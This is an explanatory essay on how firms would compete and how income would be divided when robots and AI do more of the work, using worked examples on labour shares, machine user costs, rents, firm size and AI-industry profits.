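# Capital-based and labour-based competition in an economy of capable robots and AI, and who captures the gains

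## What does it mean to compete with machines instead of workers?

In labour-based competition, firms grow mainly by hiring people, while in capital-based competition they grow mainly by buying or renting equipment and software. Every real economy has both, and economists have long studied the balance between them. Advances in AI and robotics have drawn attention to an extreme case, in which machines could do most or all of the work. The main issues are how firms would then compete and how income would be divided among workers, owners, AI suppliers and customers.

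Suppose two parcel-delivery firms each want to double their deliveries, one with more workers and the other with robots. The first advertises for drivers, trains them and promotes a few to supervise the rest. If other firms are also recruiting, it has to outbid them. The second orders delivery robots and pays a monthly fee for an AI service that plans routes and answers customers. It needs money, charging points and a supplier with machines in stock, but hardly any new staff.

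The hiring firm is adding labour, which means human work. The robot firm is adding capital, which means everything productive other than human work, including robots, vans, depots, software, and the chips and data centres behind the AI service. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) gives the simpler examples of the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. AI fits the category a little awkwardly. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call it "artificial labour", meaning that it performs tasks like a worker but investors can own it and build more of it. It counts as capital here because its income goes to an owner, not a worker.

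The labour share is the fraction of total income that people receive for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. Suppose each delivery firm has $1 million a year left after paying for fuel and other supplies. If the hiring firm pays $800,000 in wages, its labour share is 80%. If the robot firm pays $300,000, its labour share is 30%. In simple models where the two shares add up to 100%, the robot firm's capital share is then 70%.

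An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. For example, a tenth van is worth a lot to a firm with ten drivers but very little to a firm with nine. In a competitive market, marginal product determines what a driver or robot earns, because a firm keeps hiring as long as one more driver brings in more than the wage.

The equivalent of a wage for a machine is its user cost, the yearly cost of keeping it. PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026) puts retail prices for humanoid robots at about $19,000 to more than $100,000. Suppose a delivery robot costs $50,000, its owner requires a return of 8%, it loses a quarter of its value in a year, and energy and upkeep cost $3,500:

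user cost = $50,000 × (0.08 + 0.25) + $3,500 = $20,000 a year

Loss of value is the biggest item, and a machine can lose value without wearing out. As Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, next year's model makes this year's less valuable, and investors have to earn that loss back. If better robots push the loss up to 40%, the user cost rises to $27,500, even though the machine works as well as before.

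The 8% in this sum, or $4,000 a year, is the normal return, which is just enough to persuade savers to put their money into robots. Any payment above what is needed to bring an input into use is economic rent. If the robot firm holds the only permit to run robots on the city's pavements, it can charge more per parcel and perhaps earn 20% on each machine. The extra 12 points, or $6,000, are rent. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2018) separates the two in the American accounts. It counts the cost of finance, depreciation, expected changes in equipment prices and taxes as the cost of capital, and what a firm earns above all its costs as "pure profit". Simple two-share accounts put both into the capital share, so they can't show whether a high capital share comes from expensive equipment or from prices well above costs.

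The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a firm swaps drivers for robots. It is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If robots become 1% cheaper relative to drivers and the firm uses 2% more robots per driver in response, the elasticity is two.

### Why firms use both, and why workers have shared in the gains

Both firms need capital and labour. The hiring firm's drivers would deliver little without vans, phones and a depot. The robot firm needs technicians, someone to negotiate with the city, and people to retrieve machines stuck on a kerb. Firms use both because each does some things the other can't do, or can't do cheaply.

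Cost matters as much as ability. A robot with a user cost of $20,000 that delivers half as many parcels as a $40,000 driver only matches the driver's cost per parcel. The British think tank IPPR makes the general point in *Without the right policies, automation risks the transfer of income* that firms automate a task only when that costs less than employing people to do it. Firms that add machines don't always cut staff. IPPR cites Amazon, which enlarged its workforce while greatly increasing its use of robots, because lower prices brought in more orders.

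Now suppose that better vans and navigation let every driver deliver twice as many parcels. An extra driver brings in more money than before, so each delivery firm tries to recruit. Because the supply of drivers is limited, the firms bid up pay. The supply of vans can grow more easily, so when the return on vans rises above normal, savers finance more of them until the return comes back down. Part of the productivity gain therefore goes to drivers as higher wages, and another part goes to customers as lower prices because delivery firms compete with each other.

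Herbert Simon showed in 1965 that, in a full-employment economy, new technology raises the pay of whichever input is harder to expand, labour or capital, relative to the pay of the other. Labour has been the harder one to expand. The Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman, who recounts Simon's argument in *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2014), adds that the record fits it, since over the long run the real return to capital has stayed roughly constant while real wages have trended upwards.

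The argument holds only if workers are scarce and firms need them. If a robot with a user cost of $20,000 could deliver as many parcels as a driver, no firm would keep paying a driver much more than $20,000. Firms could order more robots instead of outbidding each other for drivers, so the competition that used to raise wages would mostly increase orders for machines.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

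People arguing about automation often treat an answer to one of four questions as an answer to all of them: whether wages rise, whether the labour share falls, whether owners earn rents or only a normal return, and who the owners are.

Wages and the labour share diverge most easily. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) starts from the fact that the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. The average wage can therefore rise while the labour share falls, if output per worker grows enough. For example, in a small economy with 20 workers and $1 million of income a year, robots might double that income in three ways.

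| | Total income | Workers employed | Labour share | Average wage | Income of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | $1,000,000 | 20 | 70% | $35,000 | $300,000 |
| Wages rise | $2,000,000 | 20 | 50% | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Wages fall | $2,000,000 | 20 | 30% | $30,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Fewer jobs, better paid | $2,000,000 | 8 | 24% | $60,000 | $1,520,000 |

The labour share falls in all three cases. If everyone stays employed, workers earn more than before when the labour share is above 35% and less when it is below. Average pay can mislead, as the bottom row shows. Pay per job has risen by more than two-thirds, yet workers as a group receive $480,000 instead of $700,000, and twelve of them have no wage. Edhan and Hellman find that, as an economy approaches full automation, job losses can shrink total labour income while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or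 rises.

Some evidence suggests that a falling labour share has raised wages. Autor and Kausik estimate that it accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the gain in output outweighed the loss of share. They fitted one simple production function to the whole economy, so the figure is better evidence that the effect can be positive than of its exact size. The estimate also assumes that firms compete. If the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall directly, with no rise in output to offset this.

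So the source of the owners' income matters as well as its size. In the "wages rise" row, owners receive $1 million. If the robots have a user cost of $1 million a year, that income only covers upkeep, replacement and the return savers required. If owners lose some of it, they may stop replacing robots. If the user cost is $600,000 and the rest comes from an exclusive permit, $400,000 is rent. If the city opened the pavements to rival firms, prices would fall and the robots would still be worth running.

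Who owns the robots also matters. If the 20 workers own them in equal parts through a pension fund, each has a $50,000 claim on top of a $50,000 wage. If one family owns them, the labour share and the average wage are the same, but the society is much more unequal. IPPR says that a falling labour share would not be a problem in itself if people shared capital fairly, but reports that the wealthiest tenth of British households own almost 70% of financial wealth.

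Inequality among workers is a separate issue, because it can grow while the labour share stays the same. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* distinguishes the two, and its example of inequality among workers is top performers who use AI to widen their lead over everyone else.

### Freeman's thesis

Freeman considers ownership the most important question. He argues that a technology's effect on people's well-being depends on who owns it, whatever kind of labour or capital it saves and however quickly machines overtake people. He asks the reader to imagine a robot that can take over a person's job and earn the same pay. If the worker owns the robot, the worker keeps the income and gains free time. If someone else owns the same robot, the owner receives the old salary and the worker must look for a new job, probably at lower pay. Freeman proposes that workers own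 part of the capital that replaces them, preferably through their own firms.

Freeman returned to the subject in 2016 in *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World*, a Harvard Magazine article that responds to the common argument that comparative advantage will keep people in work. Suppose a robot is twice as efficient as a person at driving and 50% more efficient at picking blueberries. Total output is highest if the robot drives and the person picks berries, so the person still has work even though the robot is better at both jobs. But comparative advantage doesn't ensure that berry-picking pays well. Freeman worried less about joblessness than about stagnant earnings and more income going to the owners of machines.

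The thought experiment generously assumes that the robot keeps earning what the worker earned. If anyone can buy the $50,000 delivery robot, competing firms will add robots and cut prices until each robot earns only its user cost, which leaves its owner the normal return of $4,000 a year. Most of the saving on a $40,000 driver then goes to customers. A displaced driver would need ten such robots, worth half a million dollars, to replace the lost salary, though cheaper deliveries would offset some of the loss. Freeman's version holds best where owners earn rents because robots stay scarce or because they have some protection from rivals.

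### Full automation is a premise

Much of the theory assumes full automation, a state in which machines can perform every kind of productive work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explicitly assumes that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute, or computing capacity, could reproduce what a person does. This includes physical work, because the paper also assumes that computers can control whatever hardware the job requires. A given job may still not be worth automating, since the compute might be more valuable elsewhere.

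Trammell and Patel also assume full automation and don't say when it will arrive. Trammell's later Forethought essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date soon after 2100. The survey appeared in 2025, before the advances of 2026, and a forecast that distant is bound to be imprecise.

The conclusions depend on the premise. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that physical skills are often harder to automate than abstract reasoning. In its numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after about 92. The labour share stays near one half for most of the time in between, and it would stay above zero permanently if physical work could never be automated. These dates follow from the example's chosen inputs and are not forecasts. Albrecht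 objects to reasoning from the endpoint at all. He calls an economy with no role for labour a "knife-edge" and stresses that any path to it includes a long period in which people and machines both still matter.

Late 2026 is somewhere on that stretch. AI agents can do a wide range of work at a computer, including software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but robots are well behind. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter, more than four times as many as a year earlier, but describes most of today's machines as research models, showpieces or early factory and warehouse workers. People are still faster than robots in factories, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

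Homes are harder for robots because their layouts differ. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that robots from the American company Figure completed 56% of trials of tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. That is rapid progress, but a delivery firm whose robots failed on 44% of deliveries would still need many drivers.

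## How does competition between firms change when output scales with machines?

If a manufacturer with 100 workers loses a fifth of its staff each year, it has to hire at least 120 people to double its workforce within a year. Experienced workers have to stop producing for a while to train the recruits. Hiring on that scale also raises pay. For example, the firm might pay $45,000 a year and have to offer $46,000 to attract ten more people. If it gives everyone else the same rise, the ten recruits cost $460,000 in wages plus $100,000 in rises for existing staff, or $56,000 each.

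Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give three reasons why human organisations become less efficient as they grow. People have limited attention and memory. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so some of it is lost when work passes from one person to another. Employees also have their own careers, so their aims can diverge from the firm's. An experienced employee who leaves for a rival also takes years of know-how along.

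A firm that grows with machines escapes some of these limits. Buying ten more robots doesn't raise the cost of the hundred it already has, and control software that works in one factory can run in another. But the firm needs money before it has sold anything, and it has to obtain chips, a site and a connection to the power grid. When many firms expand at once, they bid up the prices of these inputs instead of wages. For example, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, model an economy with a fixed supply of energy, where growing demand for AI raises the price of energy.

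Machines also lose value as better ones appear. Firooz and colleagues find that the relative price of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, fell by a factor of about 43 between 2010 and the mid-2020s, or more than 20% a year. At that rate, a firm that fills a data centre today will compete in three years with rivals that pay about half as much for the same capacity.

### How far one manager's control can stretch

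Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, traced differences in firm size to differences in managerial talent. In his model, a firm is one manager together with the workers and machines under that manager's control. A more talented manager gets more out of them, but control becomes harder as the firm grows. A simple version is:

output = talent × (workers and machines)^s

Here "workers and machines" is the combined amount of both, and s is a number between zero and one that measures how well control extends as a firm grows. If s is 0.8, doubling the workers and machines raises output by only 74%.

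Each manager expands until one more unit of workers and machines adds only as much revenue as it costs. A manager with 10% more talent runs a firm that is 61% larger when s is 0.8 and 159% larger when s is 0.9. As s approaches one, the gap widens without limit, and the most talented manager ends up running the whole industry.

Replacing workers with robots doesn't remove this limit by itself, because someone still has to decide what the robots make and deal with breakdowns. The limit rises if machines need less supervision than people, or if AI can do the supervising. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models a middle case, in which AI handles routine coordination but some decisions still need a person. Suppose each employee takes up 5% of a manager's time, 4% for routine coordination and 1% for decisions that need a person. The manager can then supervise 20 people. If AI takes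 over all the routine coordination, the manager can supervise at most 100. Firms have moved some way in this direction. The paper cites a study of more than 3,100 public companies that cut layers of management after adopting AI.

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, consider what would happen if AI could coordinate without such a limit. They distinguish competence, such as skill at coding or writing, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. In their numerical example, output per worker peaks at a certain firm size:

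best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

In the model, ordinary human workers have a coordination score of 0.75, which gives a best firm size of six workers. A score of 0.96 gives about 43. Above a score of one there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker, and one giant AI firm can supply a very large market. The formula doesn't include competence, so more skilled AI makes firms more productive but gives them no extra reason to be large.

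Copies of one AI model might coordinate better than people because they can hand over a complete record of their work and pursue the same objective. So far, though, they often coordinate no better than people. Imas and colleagues cite a September 2026 interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents working for longer.

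### The first firm to buy robots

Suppose every firm in an industry employs workers at $45,000 a year, each worker makes 1,000 units, and competition keeps the price at $45 a unit. Materials are left out for simplicity. One firm then finds a robot that can do the same work. The robot costs $50,000, its owner requires a return of 8%, it loses 25% of its value in a year, and energy and upkeep cost $5,000:

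user cost = $50,000 × (0.08 + 0.25) + $5,000 = $21,500 a year, or $21.50 a unit

If the firm sells at just under $45, it earns a rent of up to $23.50 a unit, or $23,500 a year from each robot, on top of the normal return of $4,000. It can also expand quickly without outside money. After energy and upkeep, each robot brings in $40,000 a year. Of that, $12,500 covers depreciation, and the remaining $27,500 pays for 55% of another robot, so the fleet can grow by 55% a year.

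If other firms can buy the same robot, they will enter and undercut each other until the price reaches $21.50.

| Price per unit | Customers' saving per unit | Rent per unit | Growth a firm can pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45.00 | $0 | $23.50 | 55% a year |
| $35.00 | $10.00 | $13.50 | 35% a year |
| $21.50 | $23.50 | $0 | 8% a year |

In the bottom row, customers get the whole saving and owners earn only their 8%. The first adopter's advantage lasts only until rivals obtain robots, sites and power, though a monopoly supplier of robots could keep much of the gain by charging more for them.

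Better machines can end the advantage even sooner. If next year's $50,000 robot makes 1,250 units at the same yearly cost, each unit costs $17.20 and competition pushes the price down to that level. The first adopter will keep its old robots running, because $17.20 is more than the $5 a unit spent on energy and upkeep. But each old robot brings in only $12,200 a year after those costs, less than the $16,500 needed to cover its loss of value and the 8% return.

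Firms that still depend on workers can't match a price of $21.50 unless pay falls by more than half. Their decline may be abrupt. In one of Imas and colleagues' examples, AI-only firms compete with human-only firms while AI gets steadily better at coordination. All twelve specialist workers keep their jobs until AI-only production becomes cheaper, and then all twelve lose them at once. In the version where people and AI work in the same firm, employment declines gradually. Steady employment is therefore weak evidence that jobs are safe.

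### What favours large firms, and what favours small ones

The robot example assumes that a firm can buy one robot as efficiently as a thousand. In practice, it may also have to redesign its production line and write software. Suppose this costs $1 million a year whatever the size of the factory. A firm needs about 43 robots to cover the cost at a price of $45, and 286 at $25. Small firms drop out or never enter, and the price stops falling before it reaches $21.50.

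The cost of finance can have a similar effect. If a small firm has to pay investors 12% while a large one pays 8%, the small firm's robots cost $2 more per unit of output. That hardly matters at a price of $45, but at $21.50 it makes the small firm unprofitable.

Data and copying may give large firms a further advantage. A firm that sells more collects more data about its customers and machines, which it can use to improve its AI. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents can keep improving with more data than a person could use, and that a firm can copy each improvement to all its agents. For example, a company that improves the agent that schedules its repairs can update every factory overnight, while a factory manager who finds a better way to schedule them has to teach it to other managers one by one.

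Renting weakens several of these advantages. A firm that pays for AI by use doesn't need to train a model, buy chips or hire a research team. A firm can also run an open model, which its developer has published for others to use. Competition among suppliers helps keep rents down. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that they increasingly treat rival AI services as close substitutes, which limits what any one supplier can charge. Businesses may be less willing to switch if they have built a supplier's AI into their operations.

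If AI can do the work of many departments, a viable firm may also become very small. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that it could shrink to one person directing a swarm of agents, although experts would still have to check the results and accept liability for them. *The Headless Firm* (2026) expects AI to favour big firms in industries where knowledge is stable, because it lowers the cost of running a large organisation. It expects small firms to gain where knowledge changes quickly, because big firms have more old systems to rewrite.

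Renting also makes AI less of an advantage. If every manufacturer can rent the same scheduling agent, none can charge more because of it. Lasting excess profits then have to come from something rivals can't rent, such as exclusive data, a well-known brand, a permit or a site with cheap power.

### Superstar firms before generative AI

Large firms were gaining market share well before chatbots. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used American census data on firms in six sectors, mostly from 1982 to 2012. In the average retail industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose by 2.3 percentage points every five years, compared with one point in manufacturing. Firms with more than 5,000 employees accounted for 28% of American jobs in 1987 and 34% in 2016. Sales became concentrated faster than employment did, which suggests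 leading firms could win large markets with relatively few workers.

Autor and colleagues argue that new technology and tougher competition shifted sales towards the most productive firms, which tend to have high markups (prices well above the cost of making one more unit) and low labour shares. The overall labour share can then fall even if no firm's labour share changes. Suppose two firms of equal size have labour shares of 70% and 40%, for an average of 55%. If the second grows to four-fifths of the market, the average falls to 46%. In the census data, most of the decline in the labour share came from such shifts between firms. Across manufacturing industries, each additional ten-point rise in the top four firms' share of sales over five years was associated with an additional fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added.

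These correlations do not establish the cause. Autor and colleagues doubt that it was mainly weak antitrust enforcement, because Europe saw similar trends under stricter authorities and the concentrating industries became more productive. *Welfare gains from top firms' productivity substantially reduced* (Horwich, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed summary of newer research, gives a less favourable account. It reports that technology costs since 1980 also raised barriers for new firms, and that higher markups at leading firms cancelled out much of the benefit of their productivity.

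The same arithmetic would apply to robots. If factories with few workers take customers from factories with many, the labour share falls even if no firm dismisses a worker to install a machine. But we can't tell from the history whether the winning firms would keep high markups, since that depends on how easily rivals can buy the same equipment.

### AI adoption and concentration

Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms in a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026 used AI, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that public companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than others to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. Among adopters, however, larger firms used it less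 per employee.

So far, this lead hasn't clearly turned into greater concentration. Firooz and colleagues compared American industries by how fast the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills had grown. From 2010 to 2018, the leading firm's share of sales rose by an extra 8.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of faster growth in that measure. From 2019 to 2025, the extra rise was only 0.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Markups rose faster in the AI-intensive industries in both periods, so AI may have raised profit margins without making the largest firms more dominant.

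Firooz and colleagues built a model in which firms pay a fixed cost to use AI. Large firms adopt it first and gain market share. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win back some of that share. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Since about 18% of American firms already do, they expect further adoption to reduce concentration.

That forecast depends on a narrow margin, because the model, when fitted to American data, puts current adoption at 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak. The sales data also cover only public companies, and job advertisements are a poor guide to AI use in small firms. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* that a firm with five employees that uses AI to write product listings doesn't advertise for AI specialists.

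Barwick and colleagues studied a Chinese shopping platform that began renting AI tools to its sellers in 2024 for about $14 a month. The tools write listings, suggest products and help with customer service. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), they matched adopters with similar non-adopters and compared the two groups before and after adoption. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, and the smallest sellers gained most in proportion to their size. In product categories where buyers had struggled to find what they wanted, existing sellers sold more and new ones entered. This is strong evidence that rented AI can help small firms, but these sellers all depend on one platform, which sets the fee and holds the data.

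### New firms and headcount

Several studies find that generative AI has led to more new firms with fewer staff. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, ranked American industries by how often people use Anthropic's Claude for the tasks their workers do. They compared high-ranking industries with low-ranking ones before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The number of startups rose by 20% more in the high-ranking industries, and each new firm had about 25% fewer employees. Total employment in new firms still rose by 7%. The paper combines several data sets that cover different kinds of firm, so these percentages can't be multiplied together.

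*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. It estimates that a startup with every task exposed to generative AI would have cut its staff by 8%. Average exposure was 31%, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. The losses fell mainly on junior staff. In the most exposed markets, 6% more startups formed and the average startup became 4% smaller, leaving total employment roughly unchanged.

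Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in China. They compared small areas that had more AI expertise before ChatGPT's release with areas that had less. Those with more expertise saw a jump in new small firms, which accounted for 6% of all firms founded nationwide, while fewer large firms entered.

Founders' accounts suggest a more modest effect. Gusto, an American payroll company, reports in *2026 New Business Formation* (2026) that half of new owners said AI had made starting a business much faster or cheaper. Only 3% said they probably wouldn't have started without it. That is hard to reconcile with a 20% rise in startups, although the rise applies only to the industries most exposed to AI, and founders may not know what they would have done without it.

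More startups don't necessarily make markets more competitive. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study, finds that large incumbents often buy AI startups. A thousand new firms with three employees each may also take few sales from a market leader. The studies of entry don't measure how much market share the new firms win or how long they keep it.

Established firms report little change. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no impact from it over the previous three years. Bonney and colleagues found that only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI, though firms that built it more deeply into their operations were more likely to have shrunk.

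All of this evidence comes from AI that mostly helped people with office work. It supports the view that cheap, rented tools lower the cost of starting a firm, and there is no obvious reason for that to stop as the tools improve. It is much weaker evidence about firms that could expand without people. In Firooz and colleagues' model, for example, skilled workers account for 70% of the cost of using AI, and the number of firms making goods never changes. The startup studies also come from an economy in which every firm still needs a human founder. If AI could found and run firms too, one existing company could launch a thousand businesses as easily as a thousand people could each launch one.

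A seller can start using a $14 software service in minutes, while a manufacturer has to pay $50,000 for each robot and find space for it. Findings about software may therefore overstate how easily small firms could enter industries that depend on robots.

### When robots build robots

A firm that wants more robots today depends on a manufacturer that has to hire workers, so labour shortages still slow it down. If robots could do the mining, construction and assembly themselves, the number of existing robots would limit how fast new ones appear. Suppose 100 robots can build 80 more in a year while 25 wear out. The fleet grows by 55% a year and doubles in about 19 months. If a better design lets 100 robots build 125 a year, the fleet doubles every year. Trammell and Patel stress that this differs from ordinary progress, because one improvement in an economy of self-replicating factories can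 raise the growth rate permanently.

Faster growth makes a head start more valuable. If two firms start a year apart with fleets of the same size, and both fleets grow by 55% a year, the leader will always have 1.55 times as many robots as the follower. If both fleets double every six months, the same head start gives the leader four times as many.

Several things could shrink the leader's advantage. A follower with a better design, whose fleet grows by 70% a year against the leader's 55%, would overcome a one-year lead in less than five years. The leader might also sell robots to its rivals, since sales bring in money sooner than its own factories would. And once the fleets can produce more than customers will buy at a high price, the price falls towards the user cost and leaves little money for further growth. Being first has not usually been enough to stay ahead, and Trammell and Patel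 note that much of today's economic growth comes from small new firms that take market share from incumbents, often while they are still private and closed to most investors.

Albrecht distinguishes four meanings of "robots building robots": machines need fewer workers to run them, robots relieve shortages of other inputs such as energy and materials, new machines become cheaper, and machines become easier to move to wherever they earn most. Easier movement helps rivals enter a profitable market. Cheaper machines help customers and later entrants, but they reduce the value of the leading firm's existing fleet.

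Suppose self-replication cuts the price of the $50,000 robot to $20,000, while energy and upkeep still cost $5,000 a year. The user cost falls to $11,600 a year, or $11.60 a unit. Energy and upkeep rise from 23% of that cost to 43%. If a firm can halve them through a cheap power contract, its cost advantage over its rivals is now 22%, up from 12%. As robots become easier to copy, the best power contracts and sites become more important, and a firm that secured them early may keep its advantage long after its first robots are obsolete.

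## How are the gains divided between AI suppliers, the firms that use AI and customers?

When any firm can buy a $50,000 robot that saves $23,500 a year on a $45,000 worker, competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The result changes if only one company sells the robots, because it can raise the price until a robot costs as much per year as a worker:

price × (0.08 + 0.25) + $5,000 = $45,000

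price = $40,000 ÷ 0.33 = about $121,000

Firms that buy robots at that price still earn their normal return of 8%, and customers still pay $45 a unit. The supplier takes the whole gain by adding $71,000 to the price of each robot.

Rents generally go to the companies in the supply chain that provide something scarce and hard to copy, while companies with many competitors pass their savings on. If several companies make robots but all of them need a chip that only one manufacturer sells, the chip maker can collect the $71,000. If robots and chips are plentiful but few sites have enough power, site owners can charge up to $23,500 a year for each robot's space.

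Most suppliers have some competition, which limits what they can charge. Suppose the leading supplier's robot makes 1,000 units a year, and a rival sells a robot for $50,000 that makes 800. Units made with the rival's robot cost $26.88 each, so the leading supplier can charge only about $66,000 for its own.

| What is scarce | Price of a robot | Price per unit | Who gets the $23.50 saved on each unit |
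|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | $21.50 | Customers |
| Robots, because there is one supplier | $121,000 | $45.00 | The robot supplier |
| The best robots, because the rival's are worse | $66,000 | $26.88 | Customers get $18.12, the leading supplier $5.38 |
| Sites with power | $50,000 | $45.00 | Site owners |

Even a monopoly supplier of robots may leave customers some of the gains. If each 1% cut in the product's price raises sales by 3%, the supplier earns the most by charging about $83,000 per robot, and the product then sells for about $32.

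### Chips, cloud computing and power

In late 2026, the chip maker Nvidia earns the largest profits in the AI supply chain. The table gives operating results for the third quarter, which for Nvidia ended on October 25. The revenues overlap because developers pay cloud companies, which buy chips.

| Company | What it sells | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
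| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |
| Google Cloud | Cloud computing and AI services | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic | AI models | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI | AI models | About $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | −109% |

Nvidia most closely resembles the sole robot supplier. It reported a gross margin of 74.8%, which means that a chip selling for $100 costs about $25 to produce. Operating expenses, including research, took another 8% of revenue. Some of the remaining profit rewards investors for risky research in earlier years, so it isn't all rent. But a company with close competitors could hardly charge four times its production costs.

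secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion of sales to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. If competition cut Nvidia's gross margin to 40%, the same chips would cost them about $25 billion. How much of the $35 billion saving reached their own customers would depend on competition between the cloud companies. Nvidia does expect its margin to slip to 71–72% next quarter, and Google now sells systems built on its own AI chips.

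Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out cloud computing capacity. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, puts their combined market share at 61%. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 24% to 36% in a year, while its revenue doubled. These figures include ordinary storage and software as well as AI, and Microsoft doesn't publish a separate profit for its Azure cloud.

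Much of the cloud companies' profit may be a normal return on very large investments. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter and plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. If their owners require an 8% return, the 2026 investment alone has to earn about $58 billion a year after depreciation. For now, the spending is using up their cash, and their combined free cash flow (the money left after investment) fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion.

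Depreciation is also uncertain. Google says its servers and networking equipment generally last six years. Writing off a server evenly over six years reduces its value by 17% in the first year, but Firooz and colleagues found that GPU prices fell by more than 20% a year. The difference is largest in a server's first years, so a company that has just bought most of its servers may report too much profit.

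Anyone who already has chips installed and connected to power can charge extra when others are short of them. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under multi-year deals. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) says those short-term agreements cost $5 billion in the quarter, equal to almost 30% of Anthropic's revenue.

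Landowners probably receive a much smaller part of today's spending. About 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking. The other 35% went on data centres, which covers buildings and cooling as well as land. Landowners' share could grow if chips become cheap. Companies can build more power stations, although that takes years, but a site next to an existing grid connection is harder to copy.

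### Why model developers make losses

OpenAI and Anthropic have hundreds of millions of users and some of the most capable technology in the world, but neither made an operating profit in the third quarter. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter.

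Anthropic's finances are stronger than OpenAI's. It had an operating loss of $567 million, but it would have made a profit of about 15% of revenue if share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations were excluded. The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of its own partner sales.

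Much of what customers pay a developer goes to cloud companies and chip makers. MarketWatch reports that computing and infrastructure accounted for more than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of 2026. When a developer makes a loss, investors are paying part of its costs. The loss doesn't prove that the developer charges customers less than it costs to serve them, because developers also spend heavily on training models that they haven't yet released.

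Customers are also getting lower prices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's renewed growth partly to "aggressive price cuts". Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This was less than 4% of its revenue, and higher usage more than made up for it.

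Investors nevertheless expect large profits. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. For investors to earn 8% a year on that sum, OpenAI would need annual profits of $100 billion, about twice its current annual revenue. It would need more if the profits take years to arrive.

### How open-weight models limit prices

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies can offer the same one, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. This limits what a developer can charge for its own model, just as the rival robot that makes 800 units limits the price of a better robot. The developer can charge extra only for what its model does better.

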